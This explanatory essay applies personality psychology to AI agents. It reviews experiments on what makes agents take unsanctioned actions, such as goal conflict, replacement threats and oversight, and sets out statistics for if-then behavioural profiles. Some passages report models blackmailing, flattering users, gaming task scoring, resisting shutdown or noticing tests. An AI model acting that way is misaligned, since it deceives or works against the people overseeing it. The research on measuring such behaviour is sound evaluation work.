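| Threat | Whether the agent faced replacement or restriction | Smaller and less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person would review its actions | Weak |
| Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Small |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether people could read its reasoning | Smaller and less consistent |
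| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Instruction against misalignment | Whether it was to avoid actions people would not want | Large |
| Independence instruction | Whether it was to act alone or consult people | Large |
| Reasoning instruction | How it was to think about the task | Smaller |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material it had to handle | Different for different developers |
| Date | When the scenario took place | No consistent direction |
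| Reasoning label | The name of the tag around its reasoning | Very small |

With a few exceptions, every environment included every factor. For each run, a program set each factor at random, independently of the others. Goal conflict, for example, was equally common in runs with and without oversight, so the researchers could tell their effects apart. They collected 628,653 runs, and another model, GPT-5, judged from a written description whether the agent had misbehaved.

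### Reading the results as odds

The researchers analyzed these runs with *logistic regression*, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It works with *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A chance of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and a chance of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. The method assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by some amount:

odds of misbehaving = starting odds × effect of factor 1 × effect of factor 2 × … × effect of factor 12

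The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)), where b sets the starting odds and each c is the contribution of one factor. An *odds ratio* of 2 to 1 means that a change doubles the odds. Doubling the odds raises a 5 percent rate of misbehavior to about 9.5 percent, and a 50 percent rate to about 67 percent.

Odds measure changes in rare behavior better than percentage-point differences do. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both four points, but the agent misbehaves five times as often after the first and only slightly more often after the second.

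Each combination of model and environment has its own starting odds, so the equation can describe one model that usually misbehaves in an environment and another that almost never does, even if a threat doubles the odds for both.

### What moved the agents

The four largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, making that goal conflict with the company's aims, telling the agent not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of behavior. Both kinds are part of the agent's circumstances, so this result does not compare situations with traits.

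Goal instructions and goal conflict also had much the same effect on different models. The researchers fitted the equation separately to each combination of model and environment. Of the statistically significant effects of these two factors, 92 percent were in the expected direction, toward more unsanctioned behavior. This is good evidence for situationism, because someone who knew only that a goal conflict had arisen could predict the direction of the change for most models. However, the 92 percent leaves out the cases without a clear effect, which were numerous partly because many models never misbehaved in some environments.

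The size of the goal effects is less certain than their direction. Some of the largest effects came from the email about computer chips, where Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the message when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but they accept that the motive may have been harmless. When they repeated the analysis without this and three other ambiguous environments, the goal effects became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, but their direction stayed about as consistent.

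Circumstances also explained less than the main results might suggest. For a few combinations of model and environment, the researchers ran each configuration 30 times to estimate how accurately behavior could be predicted from the configuration at best. An equation with the 12 factors and the details specific to each environment captured, on average, about half of what was predictable. The 12 factors alone often captured much less. Much of the rest presumably depends on particular combinations of circumstances or on details that the equation left out. In one environment, the random choice of which documents the agent had to review seems to have mattered a lot.

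Changing trivial cues, such as the date, the label around the agent's reasoning or the phrasing of a request, had little effect on behavior. Details relevant to the task, such as the instructions on when to report a problem, could change it substantially. These agents responded strongly to their situations, but mostly to aspects that a sensible employee might also consider.

Three of the four most powerful factors were also sentences in the system prompt. Forethought's definition counts the system prompt as part of the agent, so changing the prompt changes the agent's character. Someone choosing a model to build on can treat the prompt as part of the situation, since they will write their own, but a customer who buys a finished product can't, because the prompt comes with it.

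### Why the researchers studied changes

In the first versions of the environments, the agents typically never misbehaved, and the researchers revised the scenarios until some of them did, in some cases after about a dozen attempts. The absolute rates of misbehavior partly reflect these revisions, so a rate of 20 percent in such an environment does not mean that the model misbehaves a fifth of the time in ordinary use.

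A high rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a scenario that researchers built to produce resistance. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a suitable scenario could bring out almost any behavior. Researchers can test the first explanation by removing the threat of shutdown. Self-preservation becomes more plausible if the model then interferes much less, and is a poor explanation if it interferes just as often.

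Low rates raise the same difficulty. A newer model that interferes less with shutdown may care less about its survival, or it may have become more reluctant to meddle with processes people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior under a threat to its survival that doesn't look like a shutdown. One way to separate them is to compare how often the model interferes when doing so would save it and when it would not.

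Comparing versions of a scenario can also mislead. If researchers revise a scenario that includes a threat until the agent misbehaves, they will tend to stop at a version where the rate of misbehavior happens to be high. Removing the threat may then lower the rate even if the threat had no effect, because the new version wasn't chosen for its high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their revisions on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but it doesn't make the environments typical of real work, and some of the models noticed that they were probably being tested.

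### Where the same change has different effects

If Doris's advice about people held for models, the best guess about how a model will behave would be what most other models do in the same environment. Rates published by Järviniemi and colleagues show that this guess can be badly wrong. The table gives the share of runs with unsanctioned behavior for five of the models in three environments.

| Model | Handling a company's email | Sending the email about chips | Reviewing security decisions |
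|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 59% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Across all 23 models, the rate in the first environment was 33 percent, which poorly predicts the rate for any of these five. The rates do not fit a simple trait view either. Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved far more than GPT-5 Mini with the company's email and far less when it reviewed security decisions. Part of this reversal may not reflect character, since the researchers suspect that some models misunderstood the security task. In another environment, where agents had to check records of other agents' work for cheating, many models did not read all the records. As Piovarchy argues about people, failing to notice what matters is weak evidence of what someone would have done had they noticed it.

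The filler is a more serious problem for situationism. The researchers added it by giving the agent more material unrelated to the opportunity to misbehave, such as 16 emails to sort instead of eight, or six false security alarms instead of two. More filler raised unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, barely changed it in Google's, and had mixed effects in OpenAI's. These effects would partly cancel out in an average over all the models, so filler would seem to matter less than it does.

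A situationist can explain why adding filler changes behavior, but not why the change goes in opposite directions in different models, because every model gets the same filler. The explanation has to include something about the models, presumably how their developers trained them. An average score for each model would also hide this difference, since two models with the same average could respond to filler in opposite ways.

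### Picnics and bad smells

Järviniemi and colleagues found little effect from trivial details, but they did not try to put their agents in a good or bad mood. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much closer to the dime experiment. The researchers collected 60 "moral distractors", half short stories and half pictures, split evenly among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

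They placed each story before a moral choice and joined the two with the word "Later". The choices came from an existing collection of 1,367 scenarios, about half of which had a clearly better answer, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver. Each scenario offered two actions, and they measured the probability that the model would choose the one that followed a common moral rule. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

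Unpleasant stories lowered this probability more than neutral or pleasant ones did. The most dramatic result was for Llama 3.2 3B, where unpleasant stories lowered it by more than 30 percentage points in the clear-cut scenarios, compared with no story. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it for this model, so much of the drop came from adding any story. Comparing unpleasant stories with neutral ones better measures the effect of the unpleasantness, and by that measure the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10 points.

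The stories also affected how models judged other people. When asked about 500 everyday actions, Qwen3 4B was over 15 points more likely to call them wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. The effects were smaller and less consistent on longer accounts of real disputes from Reddit. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on either task. Pictures had much weaker effects than stories, at most about 1.6 points compared with neutral pictures.

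Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that a bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and considered what such a person would likely do. The model may have treated the question as a request to predict someone's behavior, which would make the story relevant.

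Shaw and colleagues conclude that developers should design systems that keep models out of morally troublesome contexts, much as Harman concluded about people. Their results support this for small models that answer a question without reasoning first. The results are weaker evidence about agents, which usually run on larger models, reason at length and act through tools.

### What a share of variance depends on

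None of these experiments measures how much the situation matters compared with the model. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure that seems to do so. The study combined five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate), each a short description in the system prompt of how the model should behave. The 25 combinations answered questions from a Reddit forum, then judged one another's answers for kindness without knowing who had written them. Judges that scored well themselves counted for more in the final scores. The kindest combination was Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic persona.

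The researchers attributed 79 percent of the variance in these scores to the persona and 21 percent to the model. They took the 21 percent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist when the persona changes, but a situationist could just as reasonably cite the 79 percent as evidence for their own view.

Neither should read too much into the numbers. To get them, the researchers divided the variance into two parts:

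total variance = variance between the models' averages + average variance within a model

The 21 percent is the first part and the 79 percent is everything else, so the larger figure includes both the effects a persona has on all five models alike and the effects it has on only some of them. A later section separates these two components in other data.

Even a perfect separation would describe only the personas and models in the experiment. Suppose Chang and colleagues had used milder personas, whose effects were half as large. Variance is measured in squared units, so the personas' part would fall to a quarter, from 79 to about 20, while the models' part stayed at 21. The models' share would rise from 21 to 52 percent even though the models were the same.

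| Personas | Share due to persona | Share due to model |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 48% | 52% |
| As tested | 79% | 21% |
| Twice as strong | 94% | 6% |

The choice of models matters in the same way. If five models had nearly identical training, the persona would account for almost all the variance, and adding one trained to be cruel would raise the models' share. A claim that behavior is "79 percent situational" therefore makes sense only for a stated range of situations and a stated group of models. The same is true of research on people. Experimenters who want to show the power of situations choose stark contrasts, such as a passive stranger versus an empty room, while psychologists who study traits often prefer situations that leave people free to differ.

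The variance a situation explains also depends on how often it occurs. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their agents a goal in 89 percent of runs because they expected more misbehavior with one. A factor present in a proportion p of runs contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), which is .25 at an even split but only about .10 at 89 percent. So the same effect would account for about 40 percent as much variance as it would if half the runs had included a goal. The researchers note that no sampling distribution is uniquely correct, because even giving every option an equal share depends on which options someone listed.

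Odds ratios largely avoid this last problem. If a goal conflict doubles the odds of misbehavior, it does so whether it occurs in a tenth of the runs or in nine tenths. But odds ratios still depend on how strongly the researchers presented each factor. The agents read several paragraphs about goal conflicts, while the signs that misbehavior would achieve nothing were often much subtler. Those signs may have had little effect because agents care little about results, or only because the agents didn't notice them.

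## The case for if-then signatures: stable differences in how behavior varies

Extra filler made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often. Anna and Ben differ in the same way, since she is early for meetings and late for dinners, while he does the reverse. Mischel and Shoda thought that psychologists who averaged over such differences were discarding some of the best evidence of personality. They proposed that each person has an *if-then signature*, a stable pattern in how their behavior varies across kinds of situations.

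Everyone in the dispute accepted that behavior varies across situations, but they disagreed about what makes up that variation. On the simplest trait view, a person's behavior reflects their own average, the situation's effect on everybody, and chance. Subtracting the first two should leave only chance, which would differ from one measurement to the next. Mischel and Shoda expected the remainder to contain a pattern that recurred across measurements.

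### Six weeks at a summer camp

Shoda, Mischel and Wright looked for such a pattern at a residential summer camp and published the main results in 1994. The camp treated children aged 7 to 13 who had behavior problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers followed the children unobtrusively for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks.

Newcomb had defined situations at his own camp by place and activity. But two boys at the same woodworking table are in different situations if a counselor is praising one and a child is teasing the other. The researchers therefore asked campers and staff to describe particular children as fully as they could, and noted the conditions they included in their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses." These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult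 or a child.

From this the researchers chose five situations. In the three unpleasant ones, another child teased, provoked or threatened the child, an adult warned the child, or an adult gave the child a "time out" from the group's activity. In the two pleasant ones, another child approached the child in a friendly way or an adult praised the child.

For each situation, the researchers converted a child's rate of a behavior, such as verbal aggression, into standard deviations above or below the average child's rate in that situation. This removed the situation's general effect, such as most children being more aggressive when teased than when praised. Each child then had a profile of five scores, one per situation. The researchers made two profiles per child, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated them. A correlation doesn't depend on a profile's average level, so this step also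 removed the child's own average. If the remaining variation were only chance, the correlations would average zero.

Mischel and Shoda report these averages:

| Behavior | Profile stability, all five situations | Profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
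| Prosocial (friendly or helpful) talk | .19 | .20 |

All four averages in the first column are reliably above zero. The researchers could not calculate an average for physical aggression because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after an adult's praise.

The second column shows that children also differed reliably in which of the unpleasant situations made them aggressive or compliant. For these two behaviors, then, the profiles reflect more than a broad distinction between children who react badly to hostility and children who react badly to friendliness. For whining and prosocial talk, the figures in this column could be due to chance.

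Two of the children show what a profile adds to an average. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive when other children were friendly, and not especially so after a warning. Each child had two profiles, which correlated .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. Even if both children had the same average aggression, a counselor trying to prevent an outburst would have to watch for different situations with each child.

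The study also confirmed the earlier finding that aggression in one type of situation poorly predicts aggression in another. If children have different profiles, their ranking has to change between situations, so stable signatures limit cross-situational consistency.

### Three agents that ask before acting

In this made-up example, three AI agents do office work that includes deleting files and buying supplies. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each one asks a person before acting.

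| Agent | Large deletion | Large purchase | Small deletion | Small purchase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Average of the three | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

A trait score correctly identifies C as the agent most likely to ask, but it cannot distinguish A from B. A company that fears losing data should prefer A to B, and a company that fears large bills should prefer B.

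A *distinctive profile* is what remains of a signature without the agent's own average and the effect each situation has on everyone:

distinctive profile = rate − agent's average − situation's average + overall average

The formula adds the overall average back because the other two averages both include it, and subtracting them would otherwise remove it twice. For A and large deletions, the result is 70 − 40 − 60 + 50 = +20. A asks 20 points more often than the 50 percent we would expect from the averages alone.

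| Agent A | Large deletion | Large purchase | Small deletion | Small purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 70 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Rate expected from the averages | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Distinctive profile | +20 | −20 | +20 | −20 |

B's distinctive profile is the exact opposite of A's. C's is zero in every situation, so C differs from the others only as a trait theorist would expect.

Suppose a tester measures A again and gets 70, 40, 40 and 10, while the averages for the situations stay the same. A's new distinctive profile is +20, −10, +10 and −20. To correlate it with the old one, we multiply the matching entries, add the products to get 1,200, and divide by the square root of 1,600 × 1,000, where each number is the sum of one profile's squared entries. The correlation is .95, so the new pattern is nearly the same as the old one.

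Unadjusted rates would be misleading. A's rates correlate .45 with C's because both agents ask more often when the stakes are large, even though C has no distinctive profile. If C repeated its rates exactly, the perfect correlation between the two sets would look like strong evidence of a signature, although C would only be following the average agent's pattern at a higher level. This is why the camp researchers standardized their scores within each situation.

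However, the adjustment makes a distinctive profile depend on which other agents are in the comparison. Without B, the situation averages would change and A's profile would shrink to +10, −10, +10, −10. A's actual rates are enough to predict what A will do. The distinctive profile is for deciding whether A's pattern is specific to A or shared with the other agents.

The table also shows that cross-situational correlations can be low even when each individual is consistent over time. If we correlate the three agents' rates for each pair of situations, as Hartshorne and May did for pairs of tests, the six correlations average about .24. The average would be the same even if the agents repeated their rates exactly every time.

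### How fixed connections produce changing behavior

Signatures describe behavior without explaining it. Mischel and Shoda offered an explanation in their cognitive-affective theory, which treats personality as a network of five kinds of unit:

- *encodings*, the categories in which someone interprets themselves, other people and events
- *expectancies and beliefs*, including beliefs about what they are able to do
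- *affects*, meaning feelings and bodily reactions
- *goals and values*
- *competencies and plans*, the things they know how to do and their ways of controlling themselves

Features of a situation activate some units and inhibit others. The active units then act on one another until a plan becomes strong enough to produce behavior. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and which units are connected. Activity changes from moment to moment, but the connections stay much the same unless the person learns or develops.

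In one of their examples, someone waiting for medical test results notices a worrying detail and interprets it as a threat to their health. This interpretation makes them anxious, so they look for more worrying details. It also activates a belief that nothing can be done, which makes them more anxious, and the belief and the anxiety together trigger defensive plans. A patient without that belief might notice the same detail and calmly ask the doctor about it.

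The theory can also explain behavior that looks contradictory. When his partner pays attention to someone else, a man who is unusually sensitive to rejection may think that she doesn't love him, expect her to leave, and become angry and controlling. Yet he may be more caring than most men when he first meets a potential partner or is about to lose one. On Mischel and Shoda's account, both kinds of behavior reflect who he really is, because the same network produces them.

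The three office agents can serve as a very simple version of such a system. A's rate starts at 10, rises by 40 if the action deletes something, and rises by 20 if the action is large. B follows the same rule, except that its rate rises by 40 for spending money instead of deleting. C's rate starts at 60 and rises by 20 if the action is large. Each agent's rate differs from one situation to the next even though its rule never changes.

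A trait theorist could describe A as having two narrow traits, caution about deleting and a lack of caution about spending. With only four situations, this description and the if-then one differ mainly in wording. The if-then view becomes more useful if a few connections can account for behavior in many situations, including untested ones.

Mischel and Shoda used a computer simulation to show that a network of this kind can produce signatures. They gave 100 simulated individuals different connections and exposed each to 15 situations. Profile stability averaged .66 and exceeded .20 for 90 individuals. Some individuals also had higher averages than others, although no unit in the simulation stood for a general trait. Stable averages are therefore compatible with the theory and don't require a trait to cause them. The simulation cannot show that people work this way, and the researchers acknowledge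 that how stable the profiles were depended on how much randomness they built in.

A more serious weakness is that the theory specifies little about what the units contain. Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues (2016) make this criticism in *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves*, although they work within the same framework. A psychologist who is free to choose the units after seeing the behavior can explain almost any pattern. Andersen and colleagues fill in part of the content with people's memories of those close to them. For example, if a new colleague has the same laugh and tastes as your adored older brother, you may defer to that colleague and doubt yourself in a way you don't with others at work. Experimenters can test this prediction because they can choose in advance whom the new person resembles. Anyone who applies the theory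 to an AI agent should likewise name the relevant features of the situation before looking at the results.

### Trait words as if-then patterns

Ordinary trait words may already imply some if-then patterns. Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel (2005), in *Incorporating If ... Then ... Personality Signatures in Person Perception*, found that people associated each of five common trait words, including "friendly" and "shy", with a characteristic if-then pattern. In a second study, participants who learned of someone's stable pattern used it to infer the person's motives, then inferred traits from those motives. A third study examined whether people also use such patterns when they judge others on the Big Five.

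*Deduction from If-Then Personality Signatures* (Bonnefon, 2010) gives an example based on this research. Betty is friendly with professors and unfriendly with fellow students. Most of us would call her a "kiss-up" rather than moderately friendly, although that might be her average. Conversely, people who hear that a student is a kiss-up tend to expect this pattern.

People seem to rely more on such explanations as they get to know someone. In *The personality of familiar and significant people* (2001), participants described familiar people less by broad traits and more by goals and interpretations, especially if the person mattered to them. The students in Mischel and Peake's study of conscientiousness may have judged themselves in a similar way. When Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed data from the 63 students, profile stability averaged nearly .5 for those who considered themselves consistent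 and close to zero for the others.

Most of this evidence is about how people think of character, and they could be wrong about how behavior works. Bonnefon found that people were slightly more willing to accept a conclusion about how someone else would react when they tended to react that way themselves. The findings still matter for anyone who publishes character scores. A buyer who reads that an agent is "careful" may assume it is careful when a mistake would have serious consequences, which can't be inferred from an average over all its actions.

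### When an agent's work changes

The practical case for signatures is strongest for agents that run for a long time, because their work is likely to change. An agent's expected average is the sum, over all kinds of situation, of

share of the work × rate in that kind of situation

With an even mix of the four kinds of task, A asks 40 percent of the time. Suppose its employer then changes the mix to 80 percent small purchases and 20 percent large deletions. Its average falls to .80 × 10 + .20 × 70 = 22 percent.

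| Agent | Even mix | 80% small purchases, 20% large deletions | 80% large deletions, 20% small purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22 | 58 |
| B | 40 | 46 | 34 |
| C | 70 | 64 | 76 |

A would behave exactly as before in each kind of situation, but a supervisor who tracked only the average would see it asking about half as often and might conclude that an update had made it reckless. A and B would also no longer have the same average, and which one's was higher would depend on the new mix.

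An average can also stay the same while an agent's character changes. If an update made A behave like B, A would still average 40 percent on an even mix, but it would ask before only 30 percent of large deletions instead of 70. A supervisor who knew A's signature could detect both errors by calculating the average to expect from the current mix of work. After the move to small purchases, the supervisor would expect 22 percent from an unchanged A, so an average of 40 percent would be a warning sign.

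A trait theorist could reasonably recommend a test with the same mix of tasks every time, which would prevent the false alarm. But the employer couldn't use it to predict how often A will ask in its new job, or to detect an update that made A behave like B.

People's averages have the same problem. Mischel and Shoda describe one kind of child at camp who is constantly approached, praised, warned and teased, and another to whom very little happens. Counting each child's outbursts would confuse how often others provoke them with how they respond to provocation. Since agents seldom choose their tasks, a change in the mix of tasks usually reflects the employer more than the agent. But an agent does create some of its own situations. If it orders the wrong part without asking, it may then have to decide whether to send the part back.

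### How much evidence a profile needs

A profile needs more data than an average because it divides an agent's observations among kinds of situation, and studies of people rarely collect enough. For *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected 3,512 reports of feelings from 42 people, or about 84 each. To test whether a profile is stable, we would have to divide each person's reports by both situation and period. With five situations and two periods, an even division would leave only about eight reports for each combination. Mischel says psychologists took so long to study signatures partly because such data are so expensive to collect.

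Runs of an AI agent are much cheaper, and the number needed depends on how distinctive the agent is. Let p be its true rate in some kind of situation, and d the difference between that rate and the one expected from the averages. If we know the averages exactly, the rate measured in that situation is the better guide (it has the smaller average squared error) once the number of runs exceeds

p(1 − p) / d²

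For a rate of 50 percent and a difference of 20 points, this is .25/.04, or 6.25, so seven runs are enough. A difference of 5 points requires more than 100 runs. With fewer runs than required, a tester will make worse predictions by using the agent's profile than by ignoring it.

Two profiles can also correlate highly by chance when they cover few situations. Suppose a tester measures an agent twice in four kinds of situation, and both profiles are pure bell-curve noise. Their correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, so it will exceed .50 a quarter of the time. A correlation as high as A's .95 would occur about once in 40 tries. The camp researchers could use profiles of only five situations because they averaged the correlations over many children. To make a claim about a single agent, a tester needs more kinds of situation or several repetitions.

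Critics can also point out that the stability at the camp was modest, especially the .19 for prosocial talk. This is partly because each profile used only some of the observations. If each used half, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .64 for a profile of verbal aggression based on all of them, and .32 for prosocial talk. The first is high enough to be useful, but the second is poor, so for prosocial talk a counselor would do better to rely mostly on the child's average. Signatures seem to be stronger for some behaviors than for others.

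The children were also unusual in that many had come to the camp because of their aggression. It isn't clear how this affected the results. Aggressive children may have especially marked triggers, but Mischel and Shoda expected clearer signatures in people with better social skills and self-control, because such people can adjust their behavior to each situation. Mischel cites other studies with similar findings but calls the camp results perhaps the strongest evidence for stable signatures, so the case for such signatures in people depends a good deal on one camp.

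### What could play the part of the units in a language model

An agent could have a stable signature even if nothing inside it resembled Mischel and Shoda's network, though a known mechanism could still help predict behavior in untested situations. To have a signature of its own, an agent must respond to situations differently from other agents. Two thermostats of the same make both respond to their surroundings, but neither has its own signature because they respond alike. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) overlooks this requirement when it argues that the if-then framework suits language models because their output depends so heavily on prompts and context.

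*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) examines whether variation in a model's apparent personality reflects inconsistency or a sensitivity to context like that of people. Repeated measurement can help decide this, because a context-sensitive model would show the same profile across contexts each time, while an inconsistent one would not.

Most of the theory's units have possible counterparts in a language model. For instance, the model's internal representation of the kind of request it has received could serve as an encoding, and the system prompt could supply goals. The most detailed evidence concerns affects. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters with each emotion, recorded its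 internal activity, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a characteristic direction of activity, or *vector*, for each emotion.

These emotion vectors respond to what a situation means and not just to its wording. In one test, researchers varied only the amount of a painkiller that a user reported taking, and the vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

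The vectors also influence behavior. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, used blackmail or gamed the scoring of a task. This matches part of the theory, in which a feature of the situation activates an internal unit that changes what the individual does.

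Other researchers doubt that these representations are the model's own emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. The model may only have learned from human text how emotions relate to one another. Showing that an added vector changes the output cannot rule this out, because any concept the model uses to predict text will affect that text, whether or not the emotion is the model's own. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that emotions in animals reorganize attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, while the vectors change the model's output without reorganizing these.

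The if-then view requires internal states that reliably connect situations to behavior, whether or not the model feels anything, and the vectors seem to qualify. The lack of a lasting state is a bigger difference from the theory, in which anxiety can reinforce itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent neural activity that holds the assistant's emotion. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, although the model can use information from earlier points. An agent that works for hours might sustain something like a mood this way, but their results don't establish that it does.

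Most importantly, they studied only one model, while the theory attributes signatures to differences in how individuals' units are connected. To test this, researchers would have to find two models with different signatures, trace the difference to particular connections, and show that altering those connections changes the signature.

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying situations and cite Mischel and Shoda's theory. They told two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to answer questions on 30 topics with one personality and then with its opposite, such as extraverted and introverted. They identified the neurons (single units of the network) that were active at least 10 percentage points more often under one instruction than the other. These neurons differed by topic. For a single Big Five trait, the neurons for the most dissimilar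 topics differed about as much as the neurons for two different traits. Questions on the same topic also tended to produce similar patterns of activity.

The evidence falls short of Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the models have human-like if-then patterns. They told the models which personality to express, so the neurons may show how a model plays a part rather than how it behaves by default. Questions on one topic also share vocabulary, which could produce similar activity without any common disposition. And they displayed the groups with a method that chooses directions to separate labeled topics, so some separation was likely. They did find a practical use for the differences, since adjusting neurons according to topic produced the intended personality slightly better than an earlier neuron-based method. On their own test, it scored an average of 9.26 out of 10, compared with 9.09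 for the earlier method.

In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built the theory's structure around a model, instead of looking for it inside, to simulate participants in psychology experiments. In one call, a model turned a description of a person into trait scores and if-then rules, such as that a risk of betrayal makes the person less cooperative. A second call combined these with the situation to produce a temporary state, including levels of trust and conflict, and a third used that state to choose a response. With four models, this method matched published human results better overall than simply giving the model a description of the person. But the researchers wrote the units into the prompts themselves, so this result does not show that language models form such units on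 their own.

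## How much of agents' behavior is model, situation or their interaction

Suppose a tester puts many agents in the same set of situations and records what each one does. If agents mainly have traits, much of the variation in their behavior will come from differences between their averages. If situations dominate, most of it will come from situations that change every agent's behavior in the same way. If agents have if-then signatures, a large part will come from agents responding in their own way to particular situations, and those responses will recur when the tester measures again.

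### Dividing up the variation

To compare these predictions, a tester needs a *crossed design*, in which every model faces every situation several times. Each result is then a sum of five terms:

behavior = grand mean + model + situation + interaction + noise

The *grand mean* is the average of all the results. The model term is a model's average minus the grand mean, and the situation term is a situation's average minus the grand mean. The interaction term is what remains of a model's average result in a situation after subtracting the grand mean and both of these terms. A model's interaction terms together make up its distinctive profile. Noise is the variation in results when the same model faces the same situation repeatedly.

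Take the three office agents that sometimes ask before deleting or buying something. A's rate of 70 percent for large deletions is the sum of the grand mean, A's own term, the term for large deletions and the +20 from A's distinctive profile:

70 = 50 − 10 + 10 + 20

To find out how much each term matters overall, we square it and add up the squares for all 12 combinations of agent and situation.

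| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2,400 | 35% |
| Situation | 1,200 | 18% |
| Interaction | 3,200 | 47% |

The agents' averages and the situations' averages together leave nearly half of the variation unexplained. This unexplained part comes entirely from A and B, since C's distinctive profile is zero.

### Why each combination needs repeats

These shares describe the agents' true rates, but a tester sees only whether an agent asked on a given run. If A deletes a large folder without asking, that might reflect A's character, or it might be one of the three times in ten when A doesn't ask. With one run per combination, the tester can't separate interaction from noise, because both are part of what the averages don't explain. Repeating the runs separates them, because only an interaction recurs.

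For a yes-or-no behavior with a rate of p, the noise in one run has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging 20 runs divides it by 20. For the three agents, this gives the following shares:

| Source of variation | Single runs | Averages of 20 runs | True rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 8% | 30% | 35% |
| Situation | 4% | 15% | 18% |
| Interaction | 11% | 40% | 47% |
| Noise | 77% | 15% | 0% |

A tester who ran each combination only once could not separate interaction from noise, which together would make up 88 percent of the variation. Treating all of it as interaction would overstate the agents' signatures eightfold.

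The interaction's share of the total also depends heavily on how many runs the tester averages, so it is hard to compare between studies. Two other figures are the same in every column. Interaction makes up 57 percent of the differences between agents (agent plus interaction), which matters for the dispute with trait theorists, and 73 percent of the changes between situations (situation plus interaction), which matters for the dispute with situationists.

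Many studies of language models have too few repeats to separate the interaction between model and situation from chance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same calls for qualities such as integrity. On average, 34.4 percent of the variance came from differences between calls and 33.4 percent from differences between the models' averages. The other 32.2 percent could be genuine disagreement about particular calls, chance, or both.

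Chance variation between repeated trials can be large. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, results on all nine measures varied more between trials of the same scenario than between scenarios. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeats explained only about 1 percent of the variance in performance on reasoning problems, but that figure covers only shifts that affect a whole run. Chance variation in single answers would be part of the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total.

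The harness is another source of variation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. They studied task success rather than character, but their method applies to both. Rankings of combinations of model and harness had reliabilities of at least .94 on every benchmark. Rankings of models alone had reliabilities between .15 and .84, because a different harness could change which model ranked higher. Even an infinite number of extra tasks would raise the reliabilities of the model rankings by at most .10, because the number of harnesses would still be small.

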